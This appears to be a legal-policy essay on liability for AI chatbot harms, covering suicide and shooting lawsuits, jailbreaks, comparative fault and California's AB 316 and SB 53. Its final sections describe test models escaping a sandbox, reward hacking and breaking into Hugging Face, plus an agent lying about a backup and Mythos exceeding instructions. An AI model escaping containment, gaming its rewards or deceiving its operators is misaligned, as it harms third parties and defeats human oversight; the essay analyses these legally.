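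OpenAI's argument about his earlier suicidal thoughts concerns causation more than misuse. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims in such suits to depend on causation. In California, the test is whether the wrongful act was a "substantial factor" in the death. A history of suicidal thoughts makes this harder to prove, but it does not make the user's behaviour less foreseeable, because self-harm safeguards exist to protect people with such a history.

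No court has yet ruled on the misuse defence. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the Raines' case with the others, although the Raines opposed this. In July the claimants' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). The parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

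### Terms of use

OpenAI's answer also cites its terms of use. According to Lawler, these bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's or guardian's consent, and bar anyone from bypassing its protective measures or using it for self-harm. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes another term, under which use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk".

That last term is unlikely to defeat a product liability claim. Under section 18 of the Restatement's third edition, a seller's disclaimer does not bar an otherwise valid claim for physical injury from a new product. California also lets minors cancel most contracts they sign. And the terms can't bind people who never agreed to them, such as Suzanne Adams, the Connecticut woman whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her.

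The bans on particular uses are more relevant, because a clear rule can be part of a reasonable set of precautions. But a company that forbids using its chatbot for self-harm has evidently foreseen that someone might try, so a court would ask what the company did to enforce the rule. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded their son's age as 16. If that is true and nobody checked for a parent's consent, the age rule protected him about as little as Ford's remark about high-speed tyres protected the driver of the Cougar.

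### Suicide and violence as superseding causes

Even a careless developer may argue that a later act was a superseding cause, meaning one so independent that it ends the developer's liability. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that suicide ends liability in a negligence case if the person understood the act and could control the impulse. But the defendant remains liable if the negligence produced an impulse the person could not control.

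Under the Restatement's second edition, a third person's act does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant negligent. A lock company can't escape a claim over a useless lock by blaming the burglar. Likewise, if a chatbot is defective because it encourages suicidal users, a user's suicide is the danger that the claim is about. This seems the better approach for chatbots, though OpenAI has a respectable argument under *Tate* on the negligence claims.

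Two older California cases suggest how much the form of encouragement matters. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to win forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The court held the station liable because its broadcasts had encouraged the race. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeal court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's songs had led a young man to kill himself. Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier for a general audience, whereas the station was urging on particular drivers as they drove. A chatbot is much closer to the radio station, because it replies to one person in real time about that person's own plans.

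#### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that, according to state authorities, ChatGPT had answered the gunman's questions about timing, location and weapons. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026) lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. Joshi is also suing the accused gunman for battery, so one jury could hear the claims against both the user and the developer.

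In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him. In Florida, a foreseeable crime generally does not count as a superseding cause, so the claim that OpenAI could not have known the plans matters to the superseding-cause defence as well as to duty. No ruling on the motion had appeared by early December 2026.

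The number of users supports OpenAI here. The lawyers who asked the San Francisco Superior Court to coordinate the California cases put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million in August 2025. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and that a monitoring program catches 90 per cent of such users while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of everyone else (both rates are invented, as is the share of attackers):

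700,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.9 = 630 real plotters flagged

700,000,000 × 0.001 = about 700,000 innocent users flagged

Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. Reporting every flag to the police would severely harm privacy and be of no use to them. But a model can refuse to help with a plan without reporting anybody, so the calculation answers the claim about warnings better than the claim about design.

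Joshi's best precedent is probably *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997). A shop sold a rifle to a man who was very drunk, and he then shot his former girlfriend. Florida's highest court held that the shop could be liable to her, even though the buyer committed the crime. But the clerk dealt with the buyer face to face. Joshi would have to show that the conversation made the gunman's purpose equally visible, and that a court should treat supplying a chatbot's answers like selling a rifle.

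#### What staff knew before Tumbler Ridge

The lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, largely avoid the problem of scale. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed seven of them, says that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the attacker's account eight months earlier. According to the complaints, a safety team then judged the threat credible and urged the company to tell the police, but OpenAI's leaders overruled the team and only closed the account. The attacker then opened another account. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised.

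If those allegations are true, OpenAI can't plausibly call the attack unforeseeable. But the alleged carelessness is mostly in how managers responded to a report, which has little to do with training. A claim about a trained disposition would rest on a separate allegation, reported by Michigan Public (2026), that ChatGPT did not challenge the attacker or direct her to real-world help.

The two suits over the killing of Suzanne Adams show that the same conversations can raise separate questions of causation. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Seeborg let the federal case continue because whether the model encouraged delusions and violence that caused her death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged the self-harm that caused her son's. Adams herself cannot have misused ChatGPT, since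 nothing suggests that she used it. OpenAI can blame only her son, and would have to show that his crime was a superseding cause or that he should bear a share of the damages.

### Who brought the harm into the conversation

A judge can sort these disputes by reading the whole log to see who first raised the harmful subject, whether the model resisted, and whether its replies went further than the requests.

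Some users get harmful help only by working hard to get past a model that refuses and offers alternatives. The misuse defence is most convincing in these cases, and a use-based rule fits them well. A legislature can punish the user for the resulting fraud or attack and require little more of the developer than competent safeguards.

Other users ask for harmful help and get it. The claims over Florida State University are of this kind, as is a stalking suit described by Edelson PC, in which ChatGPT allegedly helped a man write fake psychological reports about his former partner. The user is responsible for what he does with the help, but the developer may have sold a product that should have refused. The developer's responsibility depends largely on what the user had revealed in the conversation. There is little wrong with a model giving a stranger a fact from an encyclopedia, but a model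 that fits its advice to a plan the user has described is more like the clerk in *Kitchen*. A rule that binds only the user would leave the model just as able to help the next attacker. The rule also has to bind the chatbot's operator, as California's 2025 law does for self-harm, and the developer if the operator cannot change the training.

Other users ask for nothing harmful, but the model leads them to it. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the father of Mathias Habib, alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew the 15-year-old Lebanese boy into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. He died by suicide in April 2026. OpenAI may point out that he raised suicide himself after these conversations began. A court should therefore read the log from the beginning, because a user's question is weak evidence of misuse if the model led the user to ask it.

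The man in the flattery case is one of these users, since he brought a delusion to the chatbot but never asked it to strengthen that delusion. The company in the deceiving-agent case is another, because it gave the agent a lawful instruction and the agent lied to it. A rule on users' conduct does not reach either case, because neither user did anything wrong.

OpenAI says Adam Raine extracted harmful answers from ChatGPT, while his parents say it led him into dependence and then helped him. The allegations so far about his last months best fit a user who asked for help and got it, but the full chat log could change that.

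### Jailbreaks, long conversations and altered models

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the user is operating the product as sold. Developers may compare a jailbreak to the hole in Reed-Prentice's safety gate, but a court should treat it as misuse rather than modification and ask whether the developer could have foreseen it. Developers search for jailbreaks before release, so they expect users to attempt them.

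*Robinson* is still useful for its remark that no maker has to produce a machine that is impossible to abuse. An expert who spends weeks finding a weakness that competent testing had missed should not be able to blame the developer for the result. A safeguard that fails under ordinary persistence is different. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 50, and a desperate user returns to the question 50 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

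1 − 0.98^50 = 64 per cent

It would be strange to call that user a hacker. He has found a safeguard that usually works, and a developer that tested the model with one request at a time would have recorded a 98 per cent success rate.

Long conversations are even harder to describe as misuse. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. A company that builds memory into its chatbot and trains it to suggest the next topic can expect people to talk for months, as Ford could expect speeding in the Cougar. A use-based rule could require breaks or crisis referrals, which operators can add themselves, but making the model behave as well in the five-hundredth message as in the first depends partly on training.

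Fine-tuning by others is the closest match to *Robinson*. When a developer publishes a model's weights and another company retrains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, the second company has changed the product itself. The original developer has lost control of it, as Reed-Prentice had of its machine. Advocates of use-based rules have a good point here, because the party that altered the model is the one to regulate, whether the law calls it a deployer or a developer.

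The developer can still face some claims, because the defence requires that the alteration caused the injury. If the original model flatters a deluded user just as often, the fine-tuning is irrelevant. *Liriano* also suggests a duty to warn. Wang and colleagues' experiments with bad car advice showed that a narrow change can have wide effects. A developer that knows this can tell the people who download its weights to repeat the safety tests after any retraining, at almost no cost. The warning won't stop someone who wants a dangerous model, but it may help a small company that didn't know it was removing a safeguard.

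A developer that lets customers pay to fine-tune its model on its own computers has a weaker defence, because it keeps the weights, can test the altered version before anyone uses it, and can switch it off. Reed-Prentice had no such control once the machine was in its customer's factory. A use-based rule that holds only the customer responsible would therefore excuse a company that still controls the product.

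## Divide liability among developer, deployer and user

Misuse rarely defeats a claim completely. More often, several parties contributed to the harm and the jury must assign each a percentage of the fault. An investigator's reruns can't supply these percentages, because shares of fault can't total more than 100 per cent, as causal fractions can. Jurors have no formula either, so they consider how badly each party behaved and how closely that behaviour was connected to the injury, then agree on numbers.

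### When one company cannot pay

Until 1975, a Californian who was even slightly to blame for his own injury could recover nothing. The state then adopted comparative fault, which reduces a claimant's damages by his share of the fault. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court extended this rule to strict product liability. The case concerned a man who died after his car door allegedly failed, and the ruling meant a jury could consider that he had been drunk and not wearing a seat belt. Most other states also use comparative fault, but many, including Texas and Florida, give nothing to a claimant who bears more than half the fault.

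When a defendant is bankrupt, who pays depends on the type of liability as well as the percentages. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the claimant loses whatever the bankrupt company owed. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect everything except his own share from any one defendant, which can then try to recover part of it from the others.

California has combined joint and proportionate liability since 1986, when its voters passed Proposition 51. Defendants are still jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each owes only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and distress. The measure was a response to lawsuits in which plaintiffs added a "deep pocket" defendant with little fault, which then had to pay all the damages.

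Suppose, with invented figures, that a small company built the chatbot in the flattery case on a developer's model. The man's losses are $4 million in earnings and medical bills and $6 million in suffering. The jury puts 40 per cent of the fault on the developer for its training, 25 per cent on the deployer for ignoring complaints, and 35 per cent on the man for ignoring his doctor. The deployer is bankrupt and has no insurance, so only the developer can pay.

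| Rule | Economic loss | Non-economic loss | The man collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 40% of $4m = $1.6m | 40% of $6m = $2.4m | $4.0m |
| Proposition 51 | 65% of $4m = $2.6m | 40% of $6m = $2.4m | $5.0m |
| Joint and several liability | 65% of $4m = $2.6m | 65% of $6m = $3.9m | $6.5m |

The man bears $3.5 million for his own fault under all three rules. The rules differ only in who bears the deployer's $2.5 million share. Under several liability the man bears all of it, and under joint liability the developer does. Under Proposition 51, the developer pays $1 million of it and the man bears the other $1.5 million.

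California's courts kept joint liability after 1975 because they reasoned that a company at fault should bear the risk of another's bankruptcy before an injured person does. That reasoning is more persuasive when the injured person did nothing wrong than it is here, where the man's share of the fault is nearly as large as the developer's. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, would divide the unpaid share between them in proportion to their fault. The developer would pay 40/75 of the total loss, or about $5.3 million. This seems the fairest result in a case like his, though few states have adopted the Act.

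### When both companies sold one product

Proposition 51 may not help the developer if it and the deployer sold the same defective product. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp.* (1997), the fork on Shawn Wimberly's mountain bike broke, seriously injuring his face and teeth. A Taiwanese factory had welded the fork badly, and Derby had sold it without testing it. The factory settled for $135,000. The jury put Wimberly's economic losses at about $105,000 and his non-economic losses at about $300,000.

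Derby wanted the jury to divide the fault among itself, the factory, the designer and the bicycle shop. Because the factory had made the bad weld, Derby hoped to owe nothing for Wimberly's pain. The California Court of Appeal refused, reasoning that strict liability makes every company in the chain of sale responsible for the whole injury, so there are no separate shares to compare. If fault were divided, claimants would have to prove carelessness, and they could lose much of their compensation if the careless company was bankrupt or could not be sued.

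Wimberly himself had done nothing wrong. In a footnote, the court added that when a claimant is partly to blame, the jury should treat the companies in the chain as a single unit. In the example, the developer and the deployer would together bear 65 per cent of the fault, and either would owe all of it:

65% × $4 million + 65% × $6 million = $6.5 million

So the man would collect $6.5 million in California, the same as under full joint liability. Conversely, if the developer were an overseas laboratory that gave its weights away and ignored American courts, a solvent deployer could owe the $6.5 million, just as Derby had to pay for the factory's weld.

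*Wimberly* has limits. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) pointed out that the court had relied on another appeal court's opinion, which the state's highest court later removed from the published reports. However, the highest court declined to review *Wimberly* itself. A year after *Wimberly*, in *Arena v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1998), the Court of Appeal applied Proposition 51 to an asbestos claim based only on strict liability. The cases probably differ because asbestos victims have often breathed dust from many companies' products, while Wimberly's claim involved a single product, a fork. A man who talked to two flattering chatbots from rival developers would be closer to the asbestos victims' situation.

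The deployer must also be selling the product. In a 1978 case, a defective shopping cart injured a customer at a Safeway supermarket. The jury put 20 per cent of the fault on the cart's maker and 80 per cent on Safeway, which had failed to maintain the cart, and the California Supreme Court let that split stand. A bank that uses a developer's model to answer its customers' questions is arguably more like Safeway than Derby, because it does not sell the model to them.

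### The distracted driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

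In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the compensation came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums are only Tesla's third, so the full loss was:

($19.5 million + $23.1 million) / 0.33 = about $129 million

Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla did not owe the share of about $86 million assigned to McGee, who had settled with the claimants earlier. Under joint liability, Tesla could have owed the whole $129 million, less whatever McGee had paid. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla appealed.

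The division of fault may also affect the punitive damages. Florida usually caps these at three times the compensatory damages. The cap would be about $128 million if it is based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages and about $387 million if it is based on the full amount, so the $200 million award exceeds it only in the first case. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that filed a brief supporting Tesla, says the award exceeds the cap. It also argues that a maker should not pay punitive damages in a strict liability case if someone else was mostly to blame. If the appeals court agrees, developers will have another reason to argue that the user bears a large share of the fault.

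The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) goes further and argues that Tesla should not be liable at all. The claimants had said that the car should have restricted where Autopilot worked, monitored the driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019, that extra braking could cause other crashes, and that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. His use of the accelerator is a good reason to give him most of the fault but a weaker reason to give Tesla none, since drivers may well be tempted to look away when a system steers for them.

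A traffic law can punish McGee for inattention, but it can't make Autopilot check whether he is watching the road. The verdict therefore helps show that the maker may have something to fix even when the user was careless. It is less useful on training, because the alleged defects were missing safeguards, not a disposition the software had learned.

The company in the deceiving-agent case also relied on automation, but it behaved much better than McGee because it had told its agent to check the backup. A jury might still assign it some of the blame for keeping no second copy, but surely less than 67 per cent.

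### Two platforms and one injury

The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google in March 2026 divided fault between developers of separate products. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury found both companies negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube to encourage addictive use, and found that this had substantially contributed to a young woman's mental health problems. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and, after finding malice, another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owed 70 per cent of each award, or $4.2 million in total, and Google owed 30 per cent, or $1.8 million.

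These shares add up to 100 per cent, so the young woman lost no compensation for her own heavy use of the apps. She started using them as a small child, which makes her a more sympathetic claimant than the man in the flattery case. Courts usually hold adults with a mental illness to the ordinary standard of care, although some relax it when the ill person is the claimant.

MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge upheld the verdict in June. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). A second trial, against Meta and Snap, might have shown whether other juries would divide fault similarly. But Meta settled (CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*, 2026), and Law360's *Snap Inks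 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap did the same during jury selection.

In both trials, each company had designed the product it offered to the public, so neither jury had to divide liability between a company that trained a model and another that built an app on it. *Garcia*, which included a claim that Google supplied a component of Character.AI, might have raised that question, but it settled.

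### Deployers and their vendors

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's real policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. When Moffatt asked for the discount, Air Canada refused and denied that it was liable for what the chatbot had said.

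In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Moffatt's failure to open the link did not reduce the award, because a customer has no reason to think that one part of a company's website is less accurate than another.

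This small decision binds no other court, but its reasoning is hard to fault. A deployer that offers its customers a chatbot is responsible for what the chatbot tells them. The tribunal did not consider whether a supplier should share the cost, because no supplier was a party to the case and Air Canada had not explained how the chatbot worked.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier's liability. Derek Mobley says that more than 100 employers rejected him after screening applicants with Workday's software, and he alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it is not an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let much of the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The federal discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents, and the employers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants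 to Workday's software. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to join the age claim, but she has not found that the software discriminated.

Lin was concerned that if a vendor built a tool to discriminate and the employers using it did not know, neither might be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor counted as an agent. Her ruling therefore lets a rule about the use of software in hiring reach the company that sells it. But the ruling depends on the word "agent" in the statutes and on employers having delegated a task to the vendor. A developer that supplies the model for the vendor's software is one step further removed from the employers, and in the flattery case, the developer took over no task that the law regulates.

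### Is a model like an employee?

An employer is liable for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The court in *Wimberly* quoted an explanation of this rule as "a deliberate allocation of risk", under which a business bears the losses from accidents that its activity predictably causes. One could treat an AI agent as the deployer's employee, since the deployer gives it work and profits from it, and a stranger whom it injures would know whom to sue.

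This rule would also change the division of fault. In *Miller v. Stouffer* (1992), a California court held that under Proposition 51, an employer still owes its employee's whole share of non-economic damages, even if the employee bears all the blame. If a court treated the model like an employee, a deployer could not reduce its payment by showing that it had supervised the model well.

The comparison with employers is imperfect, though, because an employer's liability for an employee's actions depends on the employee being at fault, and a model has no legal duties to break. A court could instead ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been negligent. That is easy to judge for a false report about a backup and harder for a sympathetic reply to a distressed man.

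The developer also has no counterpart in an ordinary workplace, because nobody manufactures an employee. A closer comparison is a staffing agency that trains a worker and sends identical copies to 10,000 clients. When an agency's worker injures someone, courts usually ask which business controlled the work at the time, and some hold both liable. When the harm comes from a disposition the model acquired in training, such as a tendency to lie, the developer should generally be among those held liable, because its clients did not teach the model that behavior.

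In the deceiving-agent case, the deployer's position is even worse, because the company that gave the agent its work is also the victim. An employer whose bookkeeper deceives it usually bears the loss. If the company were treated strictly like that employer, it would have nobody to sue, although a client would sue a staffing agency that knew its bookkeepers lied.

### The autonomy defence in California

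Air Canada's argument would now fail in California. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the statute cited in the Carrier complaint. It bars developers and deployers from arguing in their defense that an AI acted autonomously. Unions supported the bill, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* analysis lists the state's Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet as opponents.

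The section expressly allows defendants to present other defences, evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The California Legislature's *AB 316* floor analysis notes that amendments in September 2025 clarified these exceptions. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* therefore calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

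In the flattery case, the developer can no longer argue that "the chatbot decided this by itself". It can still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen such replies, that the deployer removed a filter, or that the man ignored his doctor. The first argument is close to the forbidden defence, so a judge will have to separate evidence about what the developer could have known from the claim that the model's independence excuses the developer.

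A defence lawyer might also ask the jury to assign a share of fault to the AI itself, arguing that it is an "entity". If the jury assigned it 30 per cent, the claimant could not collect that share under several liability, because a computer program cannot pay. A court should reject this argument because it would revive the autonomy defence for part of the damages. The statute does not, however, specify how a jury should divide fault between the developer and the deployer.

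### Contracts that move the cost

A company that pays for an injury can often recover part of the money from others at fault. Suppose the deployer in the example is solvent after all, and the man collects the full $6.5 million from the developer. Without a contract on the point, the developer could expect to recover the deployer's share:

25/65 × $6.5 million = $2.5 million

A contract can change who finally pays. Developers' business terms commonly require the customer to indemnify (reimburse) the developer for claims about the customer's application, and limit the developer's own liability to about a year's fees. If the indemnity covered this claim, the deployer would owe the developer all $6.5 million, even though the jury found that the developer bore the largest share of the fault.

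The man is not a party to the contract, so it does not affect his claim against the developer. But the clause gives the developer less reason to change its training and moves the cost to a company that cannot change the training. Deployers with enough bargaining power can refuse such a clause, ask for a lower price or buy insurance, but this defence of the clauses does not hold for other deployers.

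The law sets some limits on indemnities. California courts usually require explicit wording before they read an indemnity as covering a company's own active negligence, and Colorado's new law voids some indemnities for discrimination. Some developers also indemnify deployers, most often against copyright claims, but a copyright indemnity doesn't cover claims that a deployer's chatbot fed someone's delusions.

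Settlements can have a similar effect. In California, a good-faith settlement generally protects the defendant that settles from the other defendants' claims for contribution. Derby had accepted that the factory's $135,000 settlement was in good faith, so it probably could not recover anything more for the bad weld.

### When the statute names only the deployer

A use-based statute that puts duties only on deployers does not normally abolish tort claims against developers, but it can change how a jury divides the fault. In California, breaking a safety statute generally creates a presumption of negligence. The jury in the flattery case might therefore hear that only the deployer broke a specific law, and that the developer's conduct involved a complicated use of reward signals, which would naturally lead the jury to blame the deployer more.

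Suppose this moves 15 points of fault, so that the developer bears 25 per cent and the bankrupt deployer 40 per cent. Under several liability, the man would collect $2.5 million instead of $4 million. Under joint liability, he would still collect $6.5 million. So in a state with several liability, a rule meant to protect him by making deployers more careful could cost him $1.5 million. If the rule also made deployers carry insurance, he could collect more instead.

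The result is less certain if a legislature shields developers from liability altogether. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), California's workers' compensation law barred a farm worker injured by a grape harvester from suing his employer. The California Supreme Court still counted the employer's fault, so the harvester's maker owed only its own share of the non-economic damages. The court took a different approach in *Richards v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), when an asbestos company tried to put part of the blame for a smoker's lung disease on tobacco companies. A statute then protected tobacco sellers, and the court read it to mean they had done no wrong, so the asbestos company could not assign them a share of the blame.

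If a court followed *DaFonte*, a solvent deployer could blame the shielded developer's training and leave the man to bear the developer's share of his non-economic losses. If it followed *Richards*, the jury would divide fault only between the deployer and the man, and the deployer might pay for a disposition it could not remove. If the deployer were bankrupt, as in the original example, the man would collect nothing under either approach.

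## Check for harms that involve no user

A jury can divide fault among a developer, a deployer and a user only if more than one of them took part. In the test-escape case, the developer ran the model itself, had no customer for it, and injured a stranger. The best-documented example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. An analyst can spot this kind of harm by asking who had instructed the model when the damage occurred. If it was the developer's own staff, a use-based rule helps only if its wording covers internal testing. None of the statutes compared earlier reached the test-escape case, so the stranger has to rely on law about the developer's conduct.

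### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where programmers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find security flaws and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first account of the incident that it had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capability. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet. Nobody told them to leave the sandbox or to attack another company.

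The models found a previously unknown flaw in one of OpenAI's internal services and used it to reach the internet. They then got into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers, using login details exposed online and flaws in those systems. An unreleased research prototype did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but did not tamper with its public models and data. OpenAI added in a later technical report that the agents copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. The agents also used four accounts on other companies' services.

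Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse its log of more than 17,000 actions. Their safety filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack, so Hugging Face had to use a freely downloadable model instead. OpenAI, however, had turned off its own safety filters for the models that attacked Hugging Face.

The dates in OpenAI's technical report matter for any lawsuit.

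| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call responders advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 5 July | After an internal service failed, staff found signs of a takeover with administrator rights. They shut the service down and began blocking the weaknesses they knew of. |
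| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet by a new route and broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. |
| 19–20 July | A fresh alert led OpenAI's staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same attack. |

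In its first account, OpenAI said its own security team discovered the activity, but California maintains that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. The technical report partly supports both versions. OpenAI's alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, was about an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI established what its models had done at Hugging Face only by comparing credentials with the company. By then, Hugging Face had detected the attack, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement.

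### Whether training was responsible

OpenAI's technical report also discusses why the models behaved this way. The company reviewed the training runs behind the research prototype and found that they had rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive score. This kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, increased as training went on, and so did probing of systems outside the task. OpenAI's admission deserves a good deal of weight because it is against the company's own interest.

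Training was not the only cause. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators have suggested that some are impossible. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore much more likely to come up there than one that some model had solved:

(93% / 198) / (7% / 700) = about 47 times as likely

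OpenAI also reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. In preliminary experiments, this reduced the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Similarly, adding a policy removed many of the failures in the workplace tests of Sol. The attack probably needed a model that had learned to cheat, a test it could not pass honestly, and the absence of the usual restraints. OpenAI created all three conditions, though it did not mean to reward cheating, so a court would be dealing with the same company whether it blamed the training or the test.

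### Other laboratories' disclosures

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes two related incidents. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from an isolated system and messaged a researcher, as the researcher had asked. It then went beyond the request and found its own way to the wider internet. The day before OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

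The Mythos incident was the milder one, because the researcher had asked the model to escape. But it showed the industry, three months before the attack, that a model might go further than its instructions. By late August, both Anthropic and Meta had disclosed unsanctioned actions by their models during tests of hacking ability, according to CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Nobody can use these disclosures to compare the companies' records, because a company that looks harder or reports more will appear to have worse models.

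### Why the reporting laws did not apply

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, however the models are used, and places heavier duties on the largest companies. Covered developers must notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". KQED concludes that the law did not require a report about Hugging Face, because the reporting rule covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

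That summary is mostly right. For loss of control over a model, the statute requires death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. The threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack caused far less harm than that.

But another of the statute's categories requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exclusion for tests is part of this category, and it applies only if the developer designed the test to elicit such deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception of OpenAI, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that it found the models tried to fool the automatic graders, but found little evidence that they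 tried to thwart human reviewers. OpenAI probably has the better argument on these facts, but developers shouldn't assume that everything a model does during a test is exempt.

So a rule aimed at developers also failed to cover the incident. It applied to the right company, but legislators had set the threshold of harm too high to include a serious near miss. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, still considers it strong, though he told KQED that the work isn't finished.

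#### The European exemption for research

The EU's AI Act does not cover research, testing and development on a model before the model reaches the market or enters service. OpenAI can argue that ExploitGym falls under this exclusion. The company was measuring what its models could do so that it could design safeguards, and it never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage.

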